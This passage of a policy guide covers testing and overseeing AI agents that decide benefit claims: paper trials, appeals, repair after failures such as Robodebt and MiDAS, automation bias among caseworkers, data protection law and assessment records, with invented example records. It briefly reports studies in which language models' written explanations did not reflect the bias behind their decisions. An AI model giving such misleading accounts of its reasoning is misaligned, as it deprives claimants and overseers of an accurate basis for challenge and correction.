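In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. That is a good reason to test the agent on live claims before its decisions can affect anyone.

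### A trial on paper

In a paper trial, the agent and the caseworkers decide the same incoming claims separately, and only the caseworkers' decisions take effect. In four months the agent would decide about 33,000 claims. If it disagreed with the caseworkers on 3% of them, specialists would have about 1,000 disagreements to settle. The specialists should also check a random sample of the claims where the agent and the caseworkers agreed, because both can be wrong.

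Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that flags applications for investigation, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding more applications that should be rejected. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. The city then changed how much weight each group's cases had in training, and most of the gap by nationality disappeared.

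In summer 2023 the city used the model on all incoming applications for about three months. An employee checked each flag, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register. But a flag could now lead to a real investigation, with demands for bank statements or a home visit. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others. The number of investigations mostly increased, but the model was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

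The model was disappointing, but the city assessed it fairly well because it measured the right things and stopped before full use. Chance may explain part of the reversal, since three months in one city produce a limited number of wrong flags in each group. The city could have protected applicants better by repeating the paper trial on new applications after changing the model. Smart Check also completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The benefits agency can avoid losing that comparison by keeping caseworkers on the same claims throughout the paper trial.

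### Notice, reasons and appeal

A paper trial can't show whether claimants understand a refusal or can challenge it, because none of them receives one. MiDAS did much of its harm at the notice and appeal stage. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, summarises the claimants' allegations. They said the system put a questionnaire in an online account that some people no longer used, allowed ten days for a reply and treated silence as fraud. The notice that followed gave no facts to support the accusation. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding after the deadline. Patti Jo Cahoo said she discovered a 2014 finding only when the agency refused her new claim in 2015, and that she was later evicted.

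Michigan's own figures suggest that appeals protected few people. Claimants appealed only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases (7%), yet the state later reversed about 70% of the cases that were not appealed. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent's decisions are right. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the state agreed that year to safeguards so that claimants would be told of an accusation and have time to respond.

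The benefits agency can test this part of the system before launch:

- **Delivery.** Staff check a sample of addresses by phone. If the agent refuses 30,000 claims a year and 5% of the letters go astray, 1,500 people won't know they can appeal.
- **Understanding.** Thirty claimants read a sample refusal, then state the reason and the deadline in their own words.
- **Access.** Staff submit 50 mock appeals by post, phone and website, and time each one until a person with power to change the decision reads it.
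- **Capacity.** If 10% of refused claimants appeal, the agency needs enough staff for 250 appeals a month.

If a claimant doesn't reply to a request, the case should go to a caseworker. The agent shouldn't be able to treat silence as a reason to refuse.

The letter also has to give the real reason for the decision. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what drove its decision, and Karvonen and Marks found that the models' written reasoning didn't reveal their bias. If a program applies the rules, the letter can state the figure, the document it came from and the rule it failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

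The *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025), a US court ruling in a case against the health insurer Humana, recounts patients' allegations that staff refused to give them the reports from its prediction software, and that over 90% of appeals against denials succeed. Even if that figure is right, it may be a poor guide to the denials that nobody appealed.

### Repaying and restoring people

Michigan stopped deciding unemployment insurance fraud cases by computer in August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It finished its review two years later. By February 2019 it had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people and was still looking for about 500 others who were due refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment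 insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

Refunds did not restore people's homes or credit records. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each. The State of Michigan acknowledges in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) that a 2019 court decision had already reduced the number of people who could receive anything.

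Australia is still compensating people over Robodebt. The government promised to refund the money it had recovered, and had returned A$707.9 million by the time of a first settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). That settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

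Repairing harm late is expensive as well as slow. Administering the 2026 Robodebt settlement may cost up to A$60 million, or about A$1 for every A$8 of compensation. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* puts the scheme's cost before that settlement at A$565.2 million, although the government had expected the scheme to raise A$1.7 billion.

The benefits agency should write its repair plan before launch, while nobody is arguing about blame. Staff must be able to find every claim that a particular fault affected, such as every claim that included statements from a certain bank. They should restore payments first, without making people apply again, and suspend recovery of any disputed debt. The plan should also cover losses such as loan interest and late fees, and provide letters that claimants can show to a landlord or lender.

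The agency also needs money to correct errors. If the fault described earlier cost 500 households $200 a week each for 12 weeks, the agency would owe $1.2 million in back payments alone. Staff can rehearse by planting a fault in test files and timing how long they take to list the affected households and correct the decisions.

### When not to launch

As with the information agent's pass marks, the agency should set its conditions for stopping before it sees any results. These limits are illustrative:

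| Step | The agency doesn't launch if |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Its lawyers can't identify a legal basis for automating the decision and for each rule |
| Choice of method | A fixed program would do the same job as well |
| Replay | The results don't support a wrongful refusal rate below 0.1% |
| Repeated runs | More than 1 claim in 500 changes outcome |
| Groups | One group's wrongful refusal rate is clearly higher and the team can't correct it |
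| Paper trial | The agent does clearly worse on live claims than in the replay |
| Appeals | A mock appeal takes more than two weeks to reach a person who can change the decision |
| Repair | Staff can't find and correct the planted errors within a week |

An outside reviewer should be able to add to the list. Under the Government of Canada's guide to peer review, reviewers separate minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. Reviewers should also have access to the model where possible, according to the guide, and see evidence of bias testing and of how clients can challenge a decision.

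The 0.1% limit is the most debatable. Suppose the paper trial shows that caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of claims and the agent 0.5%. Keeping the caseworkers would mean 1,500 more wrongful refusals a year. That is a strong argument for launching, but the agent's mistakes are more likely to fall on many similar households at once. The agency could reasonably set a looser limit for an agent that wrongly refuses clearly fewer claims than its caseworkers do, as long as it sets that limit before the trial and caps daily decisions to limit how many a sudden fault can affect.

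If the agent fails only on refusals, the agency could launch a version that approves clear claims and sends the rest to caseworkers, much as Canada's work-permit tools do. The agency would still have to test that version's approvals and check that the people it sends to caseworkers don't wait much longer than before.

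## Whether human approval justifies a lighter assessment

A caseworker decides every claim that the case-preparation agent works on. The agency put this agent in the middle tier because the agent's most likely error, a false flag, would usually delay a payment rather than end it. This reasoning holds only if the caseworker investigates the flag. If caseworkers approve whatever the agent prepares, a false flag leads to a refusal, and the agent has about as much authority over claimants as the eligibility agent does.

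Some scoring formulas give the lowest tier to any agent that needs approval for every action. Before using that tier, the agency should gather evidence of how well caseworkers check the agent's work, because the agent's real authority depends on those checks.

### What a caseworker can catch

The argument for a lower tier is that a caseworker can notice an odd figure, phone the claimant and reject the flag. The caseworker is also accountable for the decision, so they have a reason to check the flag and the claimant has someone to challenge.

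Nava, the company behind the caseworker chatbot, has built an agent of this kind. Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* describes a pilot with caseworkers at a children and families commission in Riverside County, California. The agent takes a client's details from the case management system and fills in a benefits application. Nava could have let it submit the form too, but left that step to the caseworker and client. The agent can't determine eligibility, but it can flag possible problems, such as a man over 70 applying for pregnancy-related support.

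An early version answered "No" to a question about homelessness because the client had a mailing address. Caseworkers spotted the mistake, presumably because they knew that homeless people often have their post sent somewhere. But Nava Labs warns that errors in this kind of data are hard to spot because they can look logical, and nobody knows how many others the caseworkers missed. Nava's caseworkers help people apply, so they can often check an answer with the client, while a caseworker at the benefits agency may never speak to the claimant.

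*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is the best evidence for a lower tier, although a clinician who took part in the consultation can check the note against memory, which other approvers may not be able to do.

Staff may also be fairly good at choosing which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares 132 AI-drafted replies to patients that staff used with 1,438 that they discarded. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Some subtle errors, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts, but a difference of 1.1 percentage points is only one or two drafts out of 132.

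### What the agent leaves out

The argument against a lower tier is that the agent selects what the caseworker sees. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter explaining that a large deposit was a one-off insurance payment. If the agent flags the deposit and leaves out the letter, the flag will look right even to a careful caseworker.

Language models have trouble with this kind of selection. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models couldn't correctly identify which case notes had information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Busy caseworkers may well want summaries most in those cases.

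*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why reviewing the draft isn't enough. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that an AI tool invented it, but nothing in the draft points to a relevant case the tool missed. To find that case, the lawyer has to redo the research. Similarly, the caseworker would have to go back to the claimant's file, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

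Omissions can affect many people even when they are too rare for a caseworker to expect one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites clinical summaries of which 3.45% had omissions and 1.47% had invented content. At that omission rate, 3,450 of the agency's 100,000 claims a year would reach a caseworker with something missing, though many of the gaps wouldn't matter.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might refuse a valid claim because of a false flag, or overlook an underpayment in a claim with no flag.

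In the experiment closest to the caseworker's job, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas *For the record* suggests that omissions may be harder to spot.

Professionals may also fail to notice that advice is biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. The participants didn't necessarily follow every recommendation, but their review did little to separate good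 advice from bad.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments with language models. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, yet they tended to move towards its answer even when it was wrong. Telling caseworkers that the agent makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

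However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The four that didn't find the bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it.

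Wrong suggestions misled the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment even on easy questions, though caseworkers are experts doing their own job and might be expected to do better than online participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The agency can't take a catch rate from any of these studies and has to measure its own.

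### When there aren't enough people to check

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only where an agency had a strong risk management framework, had analysed its networks, and monitored them continuously. These conditions make sense for IT security, which was his subject, but they wouldn't help much with a benefit claim, because a claim can be wrongly flagged even on a perfectly secure network.

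At the same event, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop, while an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration described using only specific models and monitoring them continuously. Another official said the National Institutes of Health was building a system to apply its policies and data rules to AI.

The Department of Veterans Affairs is a closer comparison because it decides benefit claims. Its officials said in July 2026 that AI wouldn't replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported incorrect information from the department's claims technology. Keeping the processors helps only if they have time to find those errors.

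IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. Rojas's remark is only one official's view, but it gives the benefits agency a good reason to check its staffing before relying on caseworkers as a safeguard. An agency that can't provide meaningful review shouldn't get a lighter assessment just because people nominally approve the agent's actions.

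### Where data protection law draws the line

Data protection law has a similar problem, because an organisation can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent.

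Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London councils, says that decisions on welfare benefits have a legal effect. It also quotes European guidelines under which human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This test is separate from the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, so the agency has to apply both.

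#### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores, but banks decide whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if banks give it a "determining role" in granting credit (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

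The same reasoning could apply to the case-preparation agent's flags if caseworkers refused almost every flagged claim. The comparison isn't exact, since SCHUFA and the banks are separate organisations, while the agency both runs the agent and makes the decision. But it would be odd for a claimant to have less protection because the same organisation does both.

In April 2025, a German regional court, LG Bayreuth, went further and presumed that a company that pays for a credit score relies on it decisively unless someone proves otherwise (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025).

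An Austrian court reached a different conclusion in September 2025 about an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. It ruled that Article 22 didn't apply because advisers made the real decision, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Advisers were trained to make their own assessments, interviewed each jobseeker first and could correct the algorithm's result. The algorithm couldn't overwrite their corrections, and job centres monitored whether advisers routinely accepted its output.

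The benefits agency could copy all of these measures. But the data protection authority had argued that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations anyway, and the court answered that nothing indicated advisers would. In its risk assessment, the agency should test whether its staff do this rather than infer the answer from training and guidelines.

#### The UK's 2025 test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the change took effect on 5 February 2026.

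The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training in the system's logic, limits and risks
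- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Human review must cover every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. It must also happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), but the ICO will follow it with a statutory code that courts must take into account.

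A decision that fails the UK test can still be lawful. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, if people can find out about the decision, comment on it, get a human to intervene and contest it. A UK benefits agency might therefore prefer to admit that its review is nominal and provide these safeguards. That would be more honest than a weak approval step, but the agent would then need the same assessment as the eligibility agent.

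Organisations may not realise that they are making solely automated decisions. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably doing so. Under Colorado's new hiring rules, adopted in November 2026, if a recruiter sees an AI score or recommendation before deciding, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The burden is on the employer to rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. The benefits agency can sensibly start from the same presumption.

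### Earning the lower tier

The case-preparation agent should stay in the middle tier only if tests show that caseworkers really decide the claims. Otherwise, the agency should give it the same assessment as the eligibility agent.

#### Planted errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors and count how many of them caseworkers catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used this method on AI reviewers, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, so the agency's test should include missing information as well as wrong information.

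The earlier estimate of expected harm for this agent was 6,000 weeks a year. It assumed 1,000 harmful errors, each costing a household 12 weeks of benefit, with later corrections repairing half of the harm. If caseworkers instead refuse every claim with an error they miss, each missed error costs as much as a wrong refusal by the eligibility agent. That is 30 weeks after corrections (40 × 0.75):

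| Share of errors caught | Wrong refusals a year | Weeks lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 30% | 700 | 21,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 6,000 |
| 97% | 30 | 900 |

If caseworkers catch 30% of planted errors, about the same share as the physicians did, 70% remain and the expected harm is about 21,000 weeks. That is closer to the eligibility agent's 30,000 than to the 6,000 first estimated for this agent. Caseworkers would need to catch about 80% of errors to reduce the harm to 6,000 weeks, and about 97% to match the information agent's 1,000. Human approval is therefore very unlikely to justify the lowest tier.

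The agency can run this test during the planned two-month trial, which would cover about 16,700 claims if every claim went through it. It could add 200 invented claims, each with a full file and a faulty draft, half containing something wrong and half leaving something out. Because the claimants are invented, nobody loses a payment. If caseworkers caught about 170 of the 200, the agency could be reasonably confident that they catch at least 80% of faulty drafts. The errors should be spread thinly, because a caseworker who finds one in every fifth claim will start looking harder than usual.

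A second AI model can help check drafts, but Fox and colleagues found that AI judges were much better at spotting wrong content in clinical notes than missing content. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the original conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the best method flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Caseworkers could likewise list the main facts in a file before reading the agent's draft, then check the draft for each one.

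#### Time per case

A caseworker who approves 40 cases an hour has 90 seconds for each. In the medical simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft note. Ninety seconds might be enough to read the agent's summary, but probably not to compare several figures with payslips and bank statements.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures what share of faulty drafts an AI reviewer catches as it makes more lookups. The reviewer caught none with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. An AI reviewer is only a rough guide to how people behave, but the agency should be careful about telling caseworkers that the agent is very accurate.

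The agency should time experienced caseworkers doing a careful check. If a careful check takes eight minutes, checking 100,000 claims a year needs about eight full-time caseworkers, compared with one and a half at 90 seconds each. A cheaper option is to spend eight minutes only on claims heading for refusal. With 30,000 of those, they would need about two and a half caseworkers, though quicker checks on the rest would miss more underpayments.

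#### Override rates

IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. An override rate means little unless the agency also knows the error rate. Suppose the agent flags 5,000 claims a year and 1,000 of the flags are false. If caseworkers reject 2% of the flags, they reject 100, so at least 900 false flags go uncorrected.

Caseworkers who rejected one flag in five at random would have a rejection rate that looks right, since 20% of the flags are false, but they would let 800 false flags stand and dismiss 800 correct ones. Specialists should therefore re-examine a sample of both accepted and rejected flags.

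#### Access to the original file

Caseworkers need to see everything the claimant sent, including documents the agent didn't use. The agency can test whether the agent's selection changes decisions by giving the same past claims to two groups of caseworkers. One group starts with the agent's draft, and the other gets only the full file. If the first group wrongly refuses more claims, the draft is misleading them.

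The design of the screen can also affect how much caseworkers rely on the flag. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but helped when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A flag should therefore link to the exact line of the bank statement that caused it. The same paper cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The agency could hide the flag until the caseworker has recorded an initial view, at least for claims that might be refused.

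Nava's agent shows which answers it took directly from a client's records and which it inferred, and caseworkers can edit both. This draws their attention to guesses such as the one about homelessness. But it could also make them less careful with answers from the records, which may be out of date, so some of the planted errors should be in those fields.

#### Power to disagree without penalty

A caseworker may have the authority to reject a flag and still have good reasons not to. If rejecting a flag requires a written explanation and accepting it takes a click, a caseworker with a daily target will accept more flags. The agency should make both choices equally quick, leave rejections out of performance reviews and survey staff anonymously about whether they feel free to disagree. It should also check whether supervisors usually reverse caseworkers' rejections.

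Training helps, but a warning about automation bias is a weak safeguard. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as a duty to put up a notice. It also notes that people could overcorrect and reject good advice, which is another reason to track correct flags that caseworkers dismiss.

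If caseworkers fail these tests, the agency can give them more time and repeat the trial, or remove the flags and limit the agent to gathering documents and filling in forms. It would still have to test the limited agent for omissions. If the agency wants to keep the flags without improving the review, it should give this agent the same full assessment as the eligibility agent.

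## What the record of an assessment should contain

Suppose the agency keeps the case-preparation agent in the middle tier because caseworkers caught 170 of 200 planted errors. Two years later, a claimant's lawyer asks how the agency knew its caseworkers were really checking the agent's work. The people who ran the trial may have left, so the agency can answer only if the record includes which version of the agent they tested, what errors they planted and who accepted the result.

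### Who will use the record

The official who decides whether to launch the agent may have only an hour to read the record. The first page should therefore cover what the agent can do to a claimant, its most likely serious error, how often testers found that error, and any objections. An official who sees only "all tests passed" has little basis for refusing to launch.

The record must contain enough for an auditor to repeat the assessment. This includes the test claims, the correct answers, the exact version of the agent, and the pass marks, with proof that the agency set the pass marks before testing.

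A claimant who appeals needs much less of the record. They need to know which version of the agent refused their claim, which rule it applied, and whether the agency already knew that the agent made mistakes on similar claims.

The team that later changes the agent needs the reasons behind its limits. If the record includes only the rule that the agent can't open files on former partners, an engineer might restore access to fix a matching problem. The engineer would be much less likely to do so if the record also included the reason, which is that a violent former partner could learn someone's new address.

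### What existing instruments ask for

Several governments and organisations already specify what to record. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public form for tools that significantly influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), government chatbots and benefits-scoring tools both need a record, so all three of the agency's agents would probably need one. Canada publishes its completed questionnaires, and M-25-21 sets out what US federal agencies' impact assessments should contain.

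In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the six items that Article 27 requires. ISO/IEC 42005 is a voluntary international standard from 2025 on AI impact assessments. California's privacy rules require businesses to assess six kinds of high-risk data processing before the processing starts, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* is the only one of the seven designed specifically for agents.

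In the table, "no" means the instrument has no dedicated field for the item, though a careful author could mention it elsewhere.

| Item | UK standard | Canada | M-25-21 | EU Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 | California | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People affected | Scale of use | Yes | Effects on the public | Yes | Yes | Number of people | Yes |
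| Possible harm to them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Test results | Yes | Expected performance | Model capability | No | Model information | No | Fairness tests |
| Alternatives | Yes | Reasons for automating | Existing process | No | No | No | No |
| Complaints or appeals | Yes | Yes | Separate requirement | Yes | No | No | Notice after an incident |
| Independent reviewer's comments | No | Separate peer review | Yes | No | No | No | No |
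| Who is responsible or approved it | Owner's job title | Responsible official | Signature | No | Yes | Names | Signatures |
| Exact model and prompt | Model only | No | No | No | Model only | No | Agent version |
| Tools and permissions | No | Links to other systems | No | No | No | No | In a linked file |
| Actions ruled out | No | No | No | No | Unintended uses | No | In a linked file |
| Events that prompt an update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
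| Events that end the approval | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who can see it | Public | Public | OMB | Regulator; public summary | Deployer decides | Regulator on demand | Deployer decides |

M-25-21 is the most useful of these for the person approving the launch. OMB requires the independent reviewer's comments to reach whoever accepts the risk, and the assessment to cover the effects of *not* using AI. The second requirement is fair to claimants waiting in a backlog.

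Article 27 covers who could be harmed and how they can complain well, but a deployer could complete all six items without reporting any test results. In similar cases, the deployer can also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. The provider probably doesn't know how many of the agency's claimants have no fixed address, though it may know the model well. Since the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the deployer can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. This saves work, as long as the agency keeps the two documents together.

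Microsoft's template has yes and no boxes for whether each decision is "reversible". Staff could tick either for a refused claim, because they can correct the decision but can't restore a lost tenancy. The template also mistakenly cites Colorado's AI Act as SB 21-169, which is a 2021 law on insurers' use of data, so a deployer should check the legal boxes before relying on them.

### What most instruments leave out for agents

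The biggest omission from most of these forms is a list of the agent's tools and permissions. Without it, two agents with the same purpose and model would get nearly identical entries, even if only one of them could send letters or refuse claims. The agency can attach the inventory of authority, which already contains this information.

The record should give the exact model and prompt because a small change to either can alter decisions. In the hiring experiments described earlier, a few realistic details in the prompt brought a bias back. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat gives its language model's full identifier, including the release date, which is much better than naming a product family, but the form has no field for the prompt.

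A prompt may be long or confidential, so the record can include a fingerprint of it, a short code that software calculates from the text. Changing even one comma gives a different code, so an auditor can check whether the prompt in use is the one the agency tested. The agency should store the prompt itself securely, along with the agent's test answers, because the provider may withdraw the model before anyone audits it.

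Actions the agency has ruled out need their own entry. If "change existing payments" is missing from a permissions list, a later reader can't tell whether the agency considered it too dangerous or just didn't need it yet.

All seven instruments provide for updates, but none makes the approval expire. If an agent has only a review date, it keeps running when nobody does the review. With an expiry date, whoever wants to keep using the agent has to get it approved again. The agency needs a plan for the day the approval expires, though, because switching off the eligibility agent without enough caseworkers would delay thousands of payments.

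Microsoft recommends storing the assessment next to the file that sets the agent's permissions, in version control software, which keeps every past version of a file and shows who changed it. A reviewer could then see immediately that someone had added a tool without changing the assessment.

### A record for the information agent

The agency's record for its lowest-tier agent can fit on about a page. The details are invented.

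| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 1.0, with the full model identifier and the fingerprint of prompt 14 |
| Purpose | Answers the public's questions from the agency's published guidance |
| Tools | Search of that guidance, and nothing else |
| Ruled out | Opening claim files; giving a personal verdict on eligibility; filling in or sending forms |
| People affected | About 100,000 a year, and anyone they ask for |
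| Most likely serious error | A wrong answer stops an entitled person from claiming, or makes them miss a deadline |
| First test | The agent gave a wrong appeal deadline twice. Staff then wrote fixed answers for all 40 deadlines |
| Second test | 300 new questions, each in two wordings. Harmful errors: 0 of 100 on deadlines and appeal rights, 1 of 80 on who qualifies, 0 of 60 on amounts, 0 of 30 on urgent help, 1 of 30 on forms and offices. The agency set the limits on 25 January, before either test |
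| Unnecessary refusals | The agent answered 91% of the questions that the guidance covers |
| What remains | The agent could choose the wrong fixed answer. No errors in 100 questions supports an error rate below about 3%, not zero. Testers covered only English, so speakers of other languages get an interpreter's number |
| Comments | The reviewing caseworker supports the launch. An advice charity asked for a link to the hardship fund, and the team added one |
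| Tier | Lowest, for the reasons in the attached finding |
| Approved by | R. Osei, manager of the enquiry service, 1 March 2027 |
| Approval ends | 1 March 2028, or earlier if the model, prompt or tools change or the agency closes its helpline |

The failed first test is worth keeping in the record because, without it, a later team might replace the fixed answers with a newer model's own wording and reintroduce the mistake.

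### An outline for the eligibility agent

The full record would run to many pages, with the test data and both reviewers' reports attached. This outline, also invented, could serve as its summary.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.3: full model identifier, prompt 31 and rules program 9, with fingerprints |
| Authority | Approves or refuses claims, with a limit of 150 refusals a day |
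| Tools | Reads claim files; records "approved", "refused" or "needs review"; fills in fixed letter templates |
| Ruled out, with reasons | Changing existing payments, because one fault could affect a whole payment run; opening protected addresses, because a violent former partner could learn one; refusing someone for not replying, because letters go astray |
| Legal basis | The agency's lawyers approved each rule. Caseworkers decide whether two people live as a couple |
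| Past claims | 1 wrongful refusal in 5,000 claims, which supports a rate below 0.1%. No wrong approvals in the 300 that staff checked, which supports a rate below about 1% of approvals |
| Results by group | No fixed address: 2 wrongful refusals in 300 claims, so these claims now go to a caseworker. Foreign documents: 0 in 300. The agency holds no data on ethnicity; changing the names on 300 claims changed no decisions |
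| Repeated runs | 600 claims, ten runs each; 1 claim changed outcome |
| Paper trial | 33,000 claims. The agent wrongly refused 17 (0.05%) and caseworkers 330 (1%) |
| Appeals and repair | The slowest of 50 mock appeals reached someone who could change the decision in nine days. Staff found and corrected every planted error in four days |
| Rejected alternatives | A fixed program alone, which couldn't read the documents; a model that also applied the rules, because 3% of claims changed outcome on repeated runs; a permanent caseworker check on every refusal, because of the staff it would need |
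| Dissent | The second outside reviewer wanted that permanent check. The head of the agency agreed to three months, followed by a check of 20 refusals a day |
| Residual risk | Without the full check, about 50 wrongful refusals a year, each costing a household about 40 weeks of benefit. A sudden fault could affect up to 150 households a day |
| Approved by | L. Marchetti, head of the agency, 3 April 2028 |
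| Approval ends | 3 April 2029, or earlier if the model, prompt, tools or benefit rules change, a tribunal rejects a rule, or monthly checks find more than 0.1% wrongful refusals |

The entry on dissent lets a later reader judge the decision. By the earlier estimate, a careful check of 30,000 refusals a year would take about two and a half caseworkers. If they caught 30% of the wrongful refusals, the check would protect about 15 households a year, and if they caught 80%, about 40. The head of the agency did not know the catch rate for this agent, so three months of full checking was a reasonable way to measure it. But if the rate was high, the reviewer would have a strong case for keeping the check.

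Recording the objection also protects the reviewer. If the agent later harms people, nobody can claim that every expert supported the launch.

### A weak entry and its repair

An entry can fill every box on a form and still be useless, as in this example from a first draft of the eligibility agent's record:

> Risk: inaccurate decisions. Mitigation: extensive testing and human oversight. Residual risk: low.

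This would fit almost any agent, and no evidence could prove it wrong. A better version describes one particular error:

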